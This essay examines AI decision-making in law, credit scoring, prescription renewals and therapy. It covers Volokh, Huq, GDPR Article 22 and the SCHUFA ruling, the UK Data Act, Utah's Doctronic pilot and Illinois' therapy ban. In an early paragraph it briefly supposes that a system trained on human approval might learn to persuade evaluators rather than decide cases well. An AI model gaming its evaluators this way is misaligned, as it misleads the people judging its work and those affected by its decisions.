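Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should judge a decision maker by its results, not by how it reaches them. He proposes a blind contest in which expert evaluators compare a program's work with that of ordinary human professionals. If the evaluators find a program's opinions at least as persuasive as an average judge's, he thinks we should be willing to let it serve as a judge.

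A blind contest is fair to the machine and much better than relying on intuition. But it measures persuasiveness, and a system trained on human approval may become better at persuading evaluators than at deciding cases. An opinion can also read well while leaving out the fact that mattered. A better contest would give some evaluators the whole file and ask them to find what each opinion omitted. Even that would not answer Tasioulas's concern, which is about what happens after the judgment as well as its quality.

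In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. He thinks a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision may protect them better, if it accounts for due process, privacy and equality. A practical advantage of machines is that they can be tested at scale. A defence lawyer could run the same case through a model a thousand times, changing only the defendant's ethnicity, and show the court any difference. Nobody can test a judge this way, and even the experiment with federal judges collected only about eight decisions per version.

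Calibrating a machine, however, requires knowing the right answers. Software that predicts whether a defendant will return to court can be checked against who returned, at least among those released. There is no similar record of how many years a robbery deserves, so researchers use the average judge's decision as the standard instead. The right Huq proposes would also do little for a defendant who cannot pay for the tests, so an independent body would have to run them and publish the results. These requirements make his proposal more convincing for bail and routine debt claims than for sentencing.

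### What consent changes

Two companies that choose the AAA's system have accepted a machine's draft in exchange for a lower bill. They could have settled their dispute by tossing a coin, so it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to settle it this way. Consent also explains why the Quebec court could annul one AI-written award without condemning all of them, since the parties in that case had agreed to a particular arbitrator's judgment and did not get it.

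It is less clear whether American courts would enforce an award that no person had reviewed. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on their terms, but Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks a purely automated award could be challenged, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). David Horton, who works in the same field, notes in the article that the Act generally prevents courts from examining an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that a single hallucinated citation would be enough to overturn an award. He also thinks federal law might override a state's complete ban on AI in arbitration. Parties who consent to AI arbitration therefore give up their claim to a human judge and most of their chance of correcting a mistake.

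That is a reasonable bargain for a construction firm with a lawyer, but less so for an employee who signed a standard contract on her first day. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes. The AAA's rules currently let a respondent refuse the AI process after a claim arrives. For consumers and employees, the law should require a new choice once the dispute exists, when they know what is at stake, and should ignore any consent in the small print.

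In criminal sentencing, the defendant's consent cannot justify using a machine the way the parties' consent can in arbitration. The state imposes the punishment on behalf of the public, and the victim has an interest in how the court reaches it. A defendant may also have little real choice. If a court offered someone in custody a sentence from a machine today or from a judge in four months, that person would be under pressure to choose the machine, even if its sentences were harsher. But an unpopular defendant might have good reason to want a machine to decide the sentence.

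A court could use a machine's consistency without letting the machine decide the sentence. The judge would choose a sentence first, then see the range that a tested model gives for similar cases. A judge who went outside the range would have to explain why in open court, and the defendant could use the comparison on appeal. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* considers a similar role for AI, flagging decisions that depart from the usual pattern in ways that suggest bias. Busy judges might learn to stay within the range to avoid having to explain themselves, so the court would also need to check whether unusual but justified sentences were disappearing.

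## Credit scores and the right to human intervention

A judge who sends someone to prison has to give reasons in public, but a bank can refuse a loan in two lines without revealing whether anyone read the application. European data protection law gives the person affected a right to human intervention, which they can use against a bank, an employer or a tax office. Unlike the rules on judges and sworn translators, it does not reserve the work for a profession.

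In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the right to human intervention to a French law of January 1978, which prohibited courts from basing decisions that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. A European directive extended the idea beyond courts in 1995, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has continued it since May 2018. AI4People raised concerns about automated decisions on creditworthiness that same year.

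### When a machine has decided alone

Rijo explains that Article 22 applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them about as seriously. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's example of a similarly serious effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A company may still leave such a decision entirely to a machine in three situations, listed in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*:

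- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

A lender that relies on a contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, Article 22 allows a machine to make the initial decision, but a person must be available afterwards if the applicant asks.

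Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, a bank could have an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 with guidelines that required human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU Court of Justice did not rule on the scope of Article 22 until December 2023.

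### The refused loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay. A German bank refused a woman a loan because of her score, according to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case*. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

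The bank, in turn, could say it had only followed the score. It could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected the woman's complaint, so she sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the Court's two main reasons. First, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law, because the credit agency SCHUFA would owe no explanation, having made no decision, while the bank would owe one it could not give.

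According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Both the credit agency and the lender must comply, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

### What the signature is worth

After SCHUFA, having a bank's loan officer sign every refusal does not help the credit agency if the officer almost always follows the score. The Court looked for the step that settled the outcome, regardless of who acted last, and in that case the step is the automated score.

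A bank makes thousands of decisions, so a regulator can detect nominal review by comparing the scores with the outcomes to see how often officers depart from the scores. The courts in Colombia and Quebec lacked this method.

The comparison can mislead, though, because a conscientious officer who reads every file will also agree with a very good score almost every time. A regulator would need to know what else the officer saw, how long the review took and whether the bank allowed officers to disagree. The Court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score before the lender no longer counts as drawing strongly on it, and a credit agency may not know how each of its customers uses the score.

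The ruling also leaves a practical problem for the applicant. An employee at the credit agency can delete a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, but only the bank's officer can grant the loan, and the officer does not know why the score is low. Human intervention will achieve little unless one of them can get the other to act.

A later ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, helps with the missing explanation. Rijo reports that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which decides what to disclose. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. The Court of Justice suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be enough. An applicant would probably find it more useful to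 learn that one unpaid phone bill made the difference than to get a page of formulas, because she can check whether the bill was hers.

Credit scoring continued in Germany after the ruling. A new provision of the country's data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, creates an exception to Article 22 for certain scores. The Datenschutzkonferenz, a body of Germany's data protection authorities, stresses in its position paper *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the exception does not by itself make it lawful to process anyone's data, so a credit agency still needs a separate legal basis. The authorities also want companies to take account of the new law's limits on scoring when a person makes the final decision.

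### Britain permits what it used to prohibit

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health information. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

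According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and efficiency. The reversal may have changed less than it seems for someone refused a loan, because lenders could often already rely on the contract exception and applicants' rights stayed much the same. The change matters more where an organisation has no contract with the person and would previously have needed consent or a specific law.

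Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If a loan officer simply follows a credit score and signs the decision, it would probably still count as solely automated.

However, the same section sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if no human has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it. Parliament distinguished real from nominal review in the same statute, and accepted nominal review where the person affected is least likely to find out.

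Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. They could rule out a ten-second check or approve one.

### The EU has not yet changed its rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state when companies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal was part of a package on data law, separate from the amendment that postponed duties under the AI Act.

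The Commission also wanted to settle an argument about the contract exception. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever "necessary" for a loan contract, because a person could always read the application. The Commission's text would allow a lender to use the exception even if a person could have made the decision. The exception would then cover most lending, and the applicant's main protection would be the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. In practice, this would bring the EU close to the British rule.

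Member states resisted part of the proposal. In March 2026 the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a draft that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone, and it also noted other deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later compromise, circulated in the Council of the EU (2026) in May, still worded Article 22 as a right. Under its explanatory text, however, a lender could still automate a contract decision that a person could also make, and should use the less intrusive method when choosing between equally effective automated ones.

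The member states agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not agreed its own (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Rudl expects it to do so in February, after which the two sides can start negotiating (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until they finish, the 2018 version of Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

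### Refunds by chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. The assistant dealt with refunds, returns and payment problems, among other things. It is most like an AI agent when it arranges a refund itself instead of explaining how to request one.

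Most of these conversations would fall outside Article 22. Telling a customer when her next payment is due is not a decision about her. Refusing her a refund is a solely automated decision if no employee takes part, but losing £20 on a pair of shoes probably does not affect her as seriously as losing a loan, and she keeps any legal claim she had against the shop. Article 22 would apply if an assistant refused her more time to pay and the missed payment then damaged her credit record.

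In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the company was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. This offer applied to many complaints too minor for Article 22 to cover. But it was voluntary, so Klarna could withdraw it at any time, and the customers who most need to reach a person may be those who owe the company money.

An AI agent might collect a loan applicant's payslips, ask her about gaps in her employment and write a summary for a loan officer, without producing a score. If officers refuse nearly everyone whose summary is unfavourable, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the summary is the decision. A lender could dispute this, because the Court ruled only on a probability value. It would also be harder to prove that officers rely on summaries than that they rely on scores, because a regulator can easily sort scores by size but would have to judge whether each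 summary was unfavourable.

### Accuracy and the right to argue

Human review can make decisions worse. Travers Smith lists consistency among the advantages of automation. A human reviewer may be less consistent, because they may respond to how well an applicant writes or whether her story is touching, much as the federal judges responded to the sympathetic defendant. People who know they can ask for a review also have an advantage over those who don't.

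Suppose a model refuses 1,000 applicants, 150 of whom would have repaid. If a reviewer has no information the model lacks and reverses 100 refusals more or less at random, about 15 of those borrowers will repay and 85 will default. The lender loses money, and the 85 end up with debts they cannot pay. Human intervention improves accuracy only if the reviewer has better information than the model or uses the same information better.

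The usual reply is that human intervention exists so that people can contest decisions. Article 22 lists it with the rights to express a point of view and to contest the result, and the three make most sense as parts of one procedure. An applicant who says "that debt is not mine" is disputing a fact about herself, and a lender does not answer her by showing that its model is right 95% of the time.

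This reply is persuasive, but it does not always require a human. Software could check the disputed debt, correct the record and recalculate the score in seconds. A person is more useful when the applicant raises something the scoring model cannot take into account, such as payments she missed while she was in a coma. A language model might understand her letter perfectly well, but the bank must still provide someone with the authority to make an exception and the duty to explain a refusal, because a reviewer who can only rerun the same score cannot help her.

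The two aims also need not conflict. A lender could require reviewers to record which new fact or argument led them to reverse a refusal, then track whether those borrowers repaid. This would show whether reviewers were adding information or just being kind to people they liked. It would also give lenders evidence they normally lack, since they never learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid. A lender could get similar evidence by approving a small random sample of rejected applicants, but it would have to accept some losses.

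Letting applicants contest decisions does little about errors that no single applicant can see. If a model lowers the score of everyone from one neighbourhood, each of them sees only an ordinary refusal, and most will not complain. To find the pattern, someone has to test the model across thousands of cases. Such testing is closer to what Huq prefers, which is a well-calibrated machine decision rather than a general right to a human one.

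## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah is testing whether prescription renewals can work much like automated lending in Europe, where software acts first and a person intervenes later, if at all.

The test concerns prescription renewals. When pharmacists dispense a refill, they supply medicine that a prescriber has already authorised. Once the authorised refills run out, the prescription has to be renewed, and generally only licensed prescribers may do this, as the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

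Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in a pilot that the state announced on 6 January 2026. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the pilot had gone live the previous December. According to the state's press release, no other state had approved a programme in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about renewals.

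### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The procedure is set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties had signed in October 2025:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside service checks their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
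3. The software queries Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription, for example at a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The software applies clinical guidelines. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or hands the case to a doctor.
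6. The pharmacist receives the renewal, labelled as coming from an AI system, and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The software is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

The database check is limited because Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not how the patient is doing. Suppose a man takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the approved list. Last month a hospital found that his kidneys were failing and told him to stop taking it, but he misunderstood. The pharmacy record still shows a regular prescription, and he tells the chatbot that he feels fine. A doctor with his full medical record would see the blood test and the hospital's letter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy discusses this kind of gap in its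 *Policy Memorandum* (2026) and acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created a *regulatory sandbox* in 2024. The sandbox lets the state's AI office waive certain state rules so that a company can try a product under supervision, if the regulator for that field also agrees. For Doctronic, that regulator is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Division promised that for twelve months it would not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the company's software renews a prescription. It also exempted the software from some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

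Every renewal carries a doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says this keeps an accountable practitioner behind every order, and that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, Utah's regulator promised not to discipline a doctor who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The regulator therefore gave up its power to discipline doctors for the renewals in which they are least involved.

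Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves every legal remedy against Doctronic. It also makes the company cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from the pilot. The state requires companies in the sandbox to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. A policy protects patients better than self-insurance because a self-insured company may not have enough money to pay a claim.

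Doctronic's terms of service worked against these protections. In May 2026, the office reviewed them and found one clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a patient had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a blood thinner was wrongly renewed, the company might have argued that the claim was worth $200. The office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

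Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The man with failing kidneys might struggle to show that anyone was careless if the chatbot had asked every question on its list.

### Three phases of review

Under the agreement, doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription has gone. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases the software passed to doctors.

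The second phase matters more to patients than the third, because the software starts sending prescriptions before a doctor reviews them. A same-day review can still catch a mistake in time, but if the review happens a week later, the patient may already have taken several doses. The state's letter to the licensing board says only that review must come "soon after" the prescription.

The state has since changed the rule for ending the first phase. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 renewals in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because renewals of allergy tablets could otherwise have counted toward the 250 needed to advance blood thinners. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but as signed it sets no pass mark.

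The list originally had 192 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, and the office says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. In its May memo, the office also proposed requiring recent laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and the diuretic chlorthalidone. These examples make it hard to accept the memo's argument that the list already excludes the drugs for which full medical records matter most. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache remedy.

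### The licensing board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Their letter is dated 20 April, although press reports placed it in March. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started.

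The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The doctor's review was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which no doctor would decide on a renewal before the patient received the medicine.

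Officials also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. But the five-member board overseeing the programme was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board but was speaking for himself, summed up what officials had told its members: "And no, you don't have a say in it." The office has since set up a working group with the licensing board and recruited an advisory group that includes clinicians and Mello, one of the pilot's critics.

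Doctors' interest in keeping prescribing to themselves explains less in the case of renewals than it might elsewhere. Mello notes that renewals requested by email are unpaid work on top of an already heavy administrative load. A doctor who handed renewals to a machine would lose little income, except from patients who would otherwise have booked a visit.

Other critics share the board's concern about the later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) told the board's chair that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned the state that human review would become occasional.

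### The case for letting software renew

The state's strongest argument is that many patients do not get the careful reassessment the licensing board describes. By one estimate in the office's memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve queued renewal requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in most states can already supply some medicines in an emergency without a prescriber's approval, and in Utah they can supply up to 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

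The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy admits that these comparisons are "not a complete defense" of the pilot. A pharmacist may know the customer, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient. An emergency supply is also meant to last until the patient reaches a prescriber, but the software can renew a drug for 90 days, more than once.

Both the company and the state cite an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. If the same share applied to deaths, friction would account for 37,500 of them. But his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal does not fix. Some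 patients also stop because of side effects or forget to take their medicine. The potential benefit is still large enough to take seriously, but the pilot has not yet measured it.

Requiring full medical records would make the software safer for the man with failing kidneys, but it would shut out some patients who have no regular doctor. In May, the office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would urge patients to let it retrieve their records or to take a free telehealth appointment, and would record why any patients declined both. Those patients would still get their medicine, and the state would learn what keeps patients from sharing their records. However, some patients who decline may have forgotten something important in their records or may prefer not to mention it.

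### The federal regulator

States license doctors, but the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical technology, including AI that directly affects care. Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the practice of medicine, which would make the state responsible for regulating it. Some experts told ABC News that the company had moved into an area the FDA regulates, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

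The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue but does not settle the legal question, and a later administration could take a different view. Utah cannot settle that question either, because its waiver covers only state rules. Meanwhile, patients depend on a state office for checks that the FDA might otherwise have made before the product reached them.

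### What the doctors agreed with

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. They are easiest to follow as 1,000 requests, although the real number was small:

| Out of 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second approved | 43 |
| Neither doctor approved | 22 |
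| The software passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| The doctor thought this was right | 193 |
| The doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is too favorable to the software because a second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had wanted more information, which could only raise the rate. A second doctor who had also looked at the 655 approved renewals would probably have questioned some of them.

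Both doctors questioned the remaining 3% of renewals. If two doctors each questioned 9% of renewals at random, both would question the same one only 0.8% of the time. The actual rate was nearly four times that, which suggests that some of these cases had real problems, unless the first doctor's objection influenced the second. The problems were probably not very dangerous, though. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that reported disagreements had received ratings no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

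Agreement shows that the software usually reaches the conclusion a doctor would reach from the same information, but not that the information was complete. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered, so a doctor reading the file of the man with failing kidneys would probably have approved the renewal too, and the error would have counted as a success for the software.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and automation bias may have made them more likely to approve. The state has begun an independent review. In a stronger test, an outside doctor would interview some patients again, with access to their full records but not to the software's recommendation.

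The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, and meeting it counts in the software's favour. But doctors who agree can all be wrong about a patient, so the pilot also needs to record what happened to people after they took the medicine.

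The 87 overly cautious referrals also made patients wait for a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But the state's office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a passage quoted by TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The company and the state are both choosing how many delays to accept to prevent one harmful renewal. Moor wanted people to make this kind of choice about values, and the state is right not to leave it to the company.

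### Thirty thousand renewals

About three months into the pilot, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. How much this shows depends on the number of renewals. If each renewal has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

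p ≈ 3/n

Even a perfect record can therefore rule out only harm rates above about 3/n.

| Renewals without serious harm | Harm rate not yet ruled out |
|---|---|
| 250 (original first phase) | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (original first two phases) | 1 in 417 |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine groups) | 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows count one renewal per patient, though some patients renewed several drugs. The third assumes that the medication groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 24 times as many renewals as in the original first two phases. At that rate, a system that handled a million renewals a year could seriously harm 100 people annually.

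The software's true harm rate could exceed even these bounds. During the first phase a doctor checks every prescription, so a clean record shows only that the software is safe with that check in place. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the harm and connects it to the renewal. Doctronic must report the adverse outcomes it learns of, but a hospital that treats a patient months later may never have heard of the company. Blood thinners are riskier than vitamins, and 250 renewals in their group without recorded harm would not rule out a harm rate of 1 in 83.

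This does not show that the software is more dangerous than a doctor. The pilot has not measured how often ordinary renewals cause serious harm, and a doctor clearing a queue late in the evening might do worse than the software. The state could find out by following similar patients who renew in the usual way. Until then, it would be sensible to relax review for the lowest-risk drugs first and keep reviewing every renewal of the others.

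### From renewals to first prescriptions

Full automation does not appear to have begun. Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to start soon, but in August the pilot was still in its first phase. The original twelve months ended in October 2026. The office can grant extensions, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it still has to decide whether the pilot will continue.

Utah has also approved other pilots, including one in which Legion Health's software renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The software must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, Legion's sets pass marks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which allows four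 disagreements, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if the two pilots count agreement in the same way. A pass mark makes the standard clear, but it also gives a company a reason to prefer reviewers who seldom object.

In October the state added three pilots, for first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

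The acne pilot delegates the most, because Nolla Health's software diagnoses the patient and chooses a treatment. It is therefore tightly limited: the software may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. At first, two independent doctors approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the software needs at least 95% agreement and must never have missed a mandatory stop. Legion needs a higher agreement rate to renew an antidepressant, but a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm and is easier to reverse.

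Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use soon leads to a much larger role for AI. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in about nine months, before it had robust evidence that the renewals benefited patients. Officials had about 40 further proposals to consider when they met the licensing board. But the state has kept the power to reverse course, which decide-to-delegate requires. After a severe adverse event in a pilot like Nolla's, the software must stop acting alone and doctors must review every case again.

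### A licence for software

Some states have banned AI from providing therapy, while lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally, according to ABC News. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to a non-human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

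Utah officials are considering one model in which the FDA would evaluate a system's training. The system would then complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and the licensing division would continue to enforce standards. Thompson objects to licensing machines because no test can show how they will handle the unexpected. This objection is weaker for a licence to renew a short list of stable prescriptions than for a general licence to practise medicine, because the software can refer unusual cases to a doctor.

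A licence for software would also need rules that doctors' licences do not. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so the licence should lapse, or at least require new tests, after any substantial change. Suspending a widely used system would also affect far more patients than suspending a doctor, and could leave hundreds of thousands of people unable to renew their medicines on the same day. A regulator might hesitate to do that even when the evidence justified it, unless the law required the company to have doctors ready to take over.

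## Laws that reserve therapy and insurance denials for licensed professionals

Illinois bans AI therapy and does not let therapists use software to comfort clients. Governor JB Pritzker signed the ban on 1 August 2025, and it took effect the same day. Utah, by contrast, lets software renew antidepressant prescriptions under supervision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower than the Illinois ban: a health insurer's software may approve care, but only a licensed clinician may deny it on medical grounds.

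### What Illinois prohibits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also forbids the professional to let AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication, which includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress
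- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, session notes and finding referrals, but they remain fully responsible for its output. If AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025), a law firm's guide, says a therapist may also send a client a message that AI has drafted. The therapist's role would then be much like that of the London doctors who approve discharge letters.

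Illinois allows AI treatment plans if a therapist approves them, but it bans AI emotion detection even with a therapist's approval. levon003 notes in the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that this rules out any tool that infers a client's mental state from a transcript. The ban might also stop a therapist from using software to flag an overnight message that suggests a client is suicidal. California, by contrast, requires companion chatbots to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts.

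The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and peer support as the work of people who have experienced mental illness or recovery themselves. A chatbot fits neither definition, so its maker would probably have to rely on the self-help exemption. In levon003's broader reading, the exemptions keep chatbots for spiritual support legal.

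These exemptions weaken the argument that only trained people can safely help someone in distress. A priest with no clinical training may counsel a depressed parishioner, as long as he does not call it therapy. The Act makes more sense as a rule against passing off unqualified help as professional care. That is a better reason to control what a chatbot claims to be than to stop a qualified therapist from using one openly.

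### Ash leaves, ChatGPT stays

The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm. It relies on complaints to find them, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. Ash, which advertised itself as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois within two weeks without waiting for a complaint, as Rinehart (2025) reports in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*.

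It is less clear whether the Act covers general chatbots. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which could include many ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is not marketed as a therapist, and Rinehart calls such conversations a regulatory blind spot. On the most natural reading, a general chatbot falls outside the ban until it or its company claims to offer therapy. If so, a company could avoid the law by changing its advertising without changing its product.

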